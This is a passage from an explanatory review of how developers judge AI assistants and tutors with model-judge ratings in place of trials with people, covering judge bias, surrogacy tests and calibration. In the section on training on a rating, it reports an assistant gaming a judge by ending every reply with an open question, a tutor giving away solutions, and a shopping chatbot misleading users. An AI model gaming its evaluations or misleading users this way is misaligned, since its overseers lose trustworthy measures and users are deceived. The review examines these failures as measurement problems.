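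However, a larger study might not have confirmed what the participants said. The people with provocations scored slightly lower on both questionnaires about reflection (medians of 3.31 against 3.59, and 3.68 against 3.79). They also agreed less with the statement that they had considered whether the AI's suggestion could be wrong (p = 0.039). That difference could be chance, because three of the 30 items across the two questionnaires differed significantly, and one or two probably would have even if provocations did nothing. But these results don't support the idea that the only problem was too few people.

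Drosos and colleagues put more weight on what participants said while working, such as one person's decision to add a criterion they hadn't thought of. These remarks show that a provocation can start a new line of thought, but they can't be used to measure how much critical thinking increased, because the paper presents only examples unique to the provocation group.

In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw on similar evidence from two tools, one for interpreting art (13 users) and one for finding privacy risks (12 users). Some users paused to think when the tool questioned them, and some were annoyed. Von Davier and colleagues argue that questions based on knowledge of the field work better than a general "Why?", but they call this part of their argument speculation, and nobody in these studies was asked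 the general question.

Other studies have found that people prefer what helps them less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with classes where physics students worked on problems themselves. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. In the psychotherapy course described earlier, one of the students' skills declined after the activity they rated highest.

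Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, found that people's opinions of an AI's explanations did not predict how well they made decisions with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but the ones that helped most got the worst ratings.

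The programming tutors tested by Brender and colleagues may be another example. One tutor was Socratic and the other made students improve their prompts. Each of the 66 students, who were taking a graduate robotics course in Switzerland, used one of the tutors for three lab sessions. In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did 0.8 standard deviations worse on the lab task than the other group. In the third, their test scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations more. A developer who relied on students' views of the tutor's efficiency, or on the first lab, would have chosen the other tutor.

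The later gain is less impressive than it looks because the Socratic group started the third session 0.52 standard deviations behind and finished only about 0.20 ahead. Groups that start unusually low tend to catch up anyway, and the tests before and after the session used different kinds of question. If the groups were equal in size, a trial with 66 people could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

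Ratings and outcomes can also agree. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After each attempt, people got either the correct answer alone, a standard explanation, an explanation that a language model adapted to their mistake, or a Socratic conversation with the model. The Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups given explanations on test questions like those they had practised. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. They did no better on a new kind of question, and some of the gain may come from the extra time.

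Before the experiment, Asher and colleagues predicted that the Socratic conversation would bring no extra learning and would feel more burdensome. Both predictions were wrong, so experts in learning can misjudge an intervention too. A judge's ratings could also be misleading. A judge would probably rate an adapted explanation, which addresses the student's own mistake, above a standard one, but the experiment found no evidence that adapted explanations taught people more.

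### A judge that makes different mistakes about each assistant

A rating can mislead even when the developer only wants to know which version of an assistant writes better replies. Suppose a reply counts as good if it addresses a real weakness in the person's argument. The developer tells one version to be thought-provoking and leaves the other unchanged. The new version writes slightly fewer good replies, but the judge often mistakes its poor replies for good ones because they contain deep-sounding questions.

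| | Old version (control) | New version (treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 50% | 45% |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Poor replies that the judge passes | 10% | 30% |
| All replies that the judge passes | 50% | 57% |

The last row is the share of all replies that pass, good and poor combined. For the old version, this is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50. For the new one, it is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.57. The judge's pass rate therefore rises by 7 percentage points even though the share of good replies falls by 5.

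Rating more replies makes the developer more confident of an improvement that did not happen. With 10,000 replies from each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5.6 to 8.4 points. An ordinary check of the judge might not reveal the problem. The judge rates 90 per cent of the old version's replies correctly and 79 per cent of the new one's, and many developers would find its overall accuracy of 84.5 per cent acceptable.

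If the judge had wrongly passed 10 per cent of poor replies in both versions, it would have reported a fall of 4 points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that if the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same for both versions, the errors only shrink the effect, here to 0.8 of its true size (0.90 + 0.90 − 1). If the rates differ even slightly, the sign of the effect can change. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that passes 90 per cent of the old version's good replies but only 87 per cent of the new one's turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent fall of 0.25 points. One known cause of unequal error rates is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

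The remedy is for people to label a sample of replies from both versions, without knowing which is which, so that the developer can estimate the judge's error rates separately. The true share of good replies is then

(share passed − share of poor replies passed) / (share of good replies passed − share of poor replies passed).

For the new version this gives (0.57 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45, which is correct. But this is only the share of good replies, which may not predict anyone's test score.

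### Whether effects on a rating predict effects on people

A developer who wants to replace a trial with a rating needs to know that interventions with larger effects on the rating also have larger effects on people. This property is called trial-level surrogacy, and here the surrogate is a judge's rating. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, wrote the paper for companies that want to release changes to AI products without testing each one on users.

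Trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's condition within trials are provably independent, so either can hold without the other. Suppose each intervention raises the average rating by 1 or 2 points and changes later scores by +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The whole effect on scores can still pass through the rating in every trial, if a one-point rise in the rating changes scores by a different amount for each intervention. Prentice's condition then holds in every trial, but a new intervention that raises the rating by 2 points is as likely to lower scores as to raise them.

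Suppose each intervention raises ratings by as much as it raises scores, but every person's rating and score contain separate random noise. The effect on ratings then predicts the effect on scores perfectly, but Prentice's condition fails, because among people with the same noisy rating, those who got the intervention still score higher on average. Developers often can't check Prentice's condition for a judge anyway. If the judge rates replies to a fixed set of test prompts, no person has both a rating and a test score.

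Even with many past trials, noise can hide a strong relationship. In Schultzberg's illustration, interventions in a customer-support assistant have true effects on the rating with a variance of 4, and the noise in each estimate has a variance of 1. So only 4/5 of the variance in the estimates is real. For effects on customers, the true variance and the noise variance are both 0.09, so half is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the analyst will see

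0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

An analyst can correct for the noise by subtracting its variance from each observed variance, using each trial's standard errors. In this example, the squared covariance between the two effects is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the observed variances gives 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24, while using the corrected variances gives 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

This correction works only if the noise in the ratings is unrelated to the noise in the outcomes, so the judge should not rate conversations with the people who later take the test. In a simulation where the two kinds of noise had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected R² averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. The correction also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 past interventions, noise as large as the signal and a true R² of 0.5, its typical error was still 0.17. Running 200 trials of interventions meant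 to improve reasoning, with 3,140 people in each, would take 628,000 people.

### Ship, test or drop

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a decision rule. For a new change, the developer knows only its estimated effect on the rating, x. Past interventions supply a predicted effect on users, m(x), and the variance v of the true effect around that prediction. If effects follow a bell curve, the chance that the change does no good or does harm is

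P(effect ≤ 0 | x) = Φ(−m(x)/√v),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The developer ships the change if this chance is at most, say, 10 per cent, drops it if the chance of a benefit is at most 10 per cent, and otherwise runs a randomised trial. In the illustration, a rating gain of 2.94 points predicts a benefit of 0.28 points with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is just enough to ship.

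| True R² | Rating gain needed to ship | Shipped | Dropped | Sent to a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with a rating that predicts effects extremely well, more than half of the changes would therefore still need a trial. The rule also limits only the chance that a change fails to help, so it allows an occasional change that does serious harm.

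The past interventions must be of the same kind as the new one. Suppose that changes in wording lower both the rating and the outcome by 3 points on average, and new models raise both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The R² between them is then zero within each kind, but 0.81 when an analyst combines the two kinds. Similarly, showing that a judge's ratings rank strong and weak models correctly is little evidence that they can correctly rank two ways of asking the letter-writer for reasons.

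Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy experiments. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, R² was only 0.023. Shipping a change on ratings alone required a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every change went to a trial.

Noise would have reduced R² by only about a third, so it was not the main reason for this result. A likelier reason is that the judge rated clarity, while a headline can attract clicks by being vague. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are poor judges in general. But a "thought-provoking" rating could have the same problem, since whether a question sounds deep may have little to do with whether it helps anyone check an argument.

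### Why some shipped changes still need a trial

Once a developer starts shipping the highest-rated changes on the rating alone, it no longer measures their outcomes. If these changes stop helping people, the results from trials of middling changes may look the same as before. Schultzberg therefore recommends running a randomised trial on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship, and possibly of those it would drop.

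In one simulation, a developer considers 150 changes per period and ships about 19, promising that at most 10 per cent of those will fail to help. At some point, rating gains beyond 2 points start to come with worse outcomes for users, and the share of shipped changes that fail to help rises to 31 per cent, or about six per period. Monitoring only the changes that still go to trial detects the problem in 1.7 per cent of runs. When the developer also runs trials on 40 per cent of the shipped changes, monitoring detects it in 96 per cent of runs, typically three or four periods after it begins.

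### Calibrating a judge on a small sample of outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper way to use a judge, called Causal Judge Evaluation, which applies the idea of a surrogate index to ratings. The developer measures the real outcome for a small sample and uses it to learn what outcome each rating predicts, requiring that a higher rating never predict a worse outcome. The prediction can also account for the reply's length, since judges often favour long replies. The developer then converts all the other ratings into predicted outcomes.

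The most useful step is the *residual audit*. A residual is the real outcome minus the predicted one. For each new assistant, the developer measures a few real outcomes and checks whether the residuals average zero. Suppose that in earlier data, people whose reply was rated 5 averaged 12 on the later test, and people whose reply was rated 8 averaged 13. A new assistant's replies are all rated 8, so the predicted average is 13. If 200 of its users take the test and average 12.2, the prediction is 0.8 points too high, which is more than chance would explain. The developer should then recalibrate the judge or stop using it for this assistant.

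Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five versions of an assistant, one of them deliberately unhelpful. With outcomes for 5 per cent of the replies, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99 per cent of the time and cost one-fourteenth as much as measuring every outcome. The calibrated ratings overestimated the quality of the unhelpful version, but the audit detected the problem.

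Confidence intervals based on the raw ratings contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. They accounted for the number of replies rated but not for the difference between a rating and an outcome, so they were narrow and centred on the wrong number. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Even with stabilised weights, importance weighting got only 47 per cent of pairs correct, no better than guessing.

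However, the "real outcome" in this test was a score from GPT-5. The experiment shows that a developer can recover an expensive model's ratings from a cheap model's ratings plus a small sample of the expensive model's. It doesn't show that either model's ratings match people's, or that a reply with a high GPT-5 score changed how anyone reasons.

The savings would also be much smaller for the letter-writer. In the benchmark, an outcome cost 16 times as much as a rating. A later test costs tens of dollars and requires a week's wait, and the audit needs enough of these tests to detect an error as large as the effect of interest. If the residuals vary about as much as the scores, detecting an average error of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 785 people per assistant, which is half the size of a group in an ordinary trial.

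Calibrating on ordinary conversations can also bring back confounding, since careful people's messages may get replies that are rated higher. Data from a trial with randomly assigned replies would avoid this.

### How training on a rating weakens it

Ratings are also vulnerable to the metric gaming described earlier. Suppose 30 of an assistant's 100 replies identify a weak step in the person's argument, and 27 of those 30 end with an open question, as do seven of the other 70. A judge who passes every reply that ends with an open question is crude but useful, because 27 of the 34 replies that pass (79 per cent) identify a weak step.

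The developer then trains the assistant to pass, and the assistant learns the easiest way to do so, which is to end every reply with an open question. The pass rate rises from 34 to 100 per cent, while the number of replies that identify a weak step stays at 30. A pass no longer helps distinguish those 30 replies from the rest, even though the judge still applies the same rule perfectly.

Choosing among finished replies causes a milder form of the same problem. If a developer writes 100 questions and keeps the one with the highest rating, the judge will tend to have overrated it. When the judge's errors vary as much as real quality, about half of its lead in rating over the average question is error.

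Teams can also lose a safety margin unintentionally. In Schultzberg's example with an R² of 0.6, only 4.9 per cent of shipped changes fail to help, below the 10 per cent limit, because many of them have ratings well above the threshold. If a team keeps revising each change until its rating just passes, most shipped changes will have ratings near the threshold, where the risk of not helping is close to 10 per cent.

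*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a similar conflict in training tutors. In one study, rewarding a tutor for simulated students' immediate success on a problem made it give away more solutions, while stricter rewards for good teaching led to fewer solved problems. Checking the trained tutor with a second judge only partly helps, because the two judges may share biases. The shopping chatbot described earlier, which learned to mislead people about televisions, shows that ratings from real users don't solve the problem either.

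### When a rating is enough

A developer can rely on a rating in place of a later test if several things hold at once.

| What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The judge makes the same errors about both assistants | People label replies from both without knowing which is which |
| Effects on the rating have predicted effects on a later unassisted test | Compare many randomised trials, after removing noise |
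| The new intervention resembles the ones in those trials | Define the kinds of intervention before looking at results |
| The rating gain is large enough to make harm unlikely | Calculate the chance that the effect is zero or negative |
| The relationship still holds | Run trials on randomly chosen changes, especially after a new model, a new judge or training on the rating |

Nobody appears to have checked a "thought-provoking" rating in this way. The second condition is the hardest, since few trials include a delayed test.

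Ratings are still useful for decisions that don't depend on how people reason later. A judge can reject replies that are rude, false or off topic, and catch an assistant that gives away an answer it was supposed to withhold. A judge can also narrow a long list of wordings before a trial, as a simulated user can.

Within a trial, a judge can check whether the intervention happened. If an assistant told to ask for reasons did so at only 30 per cent of eligible turns, a disappointing test result may mean only that it rarely asked. The scale in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* suits this purpose because it measures how much help a reply gives rather than whether that amount is best.
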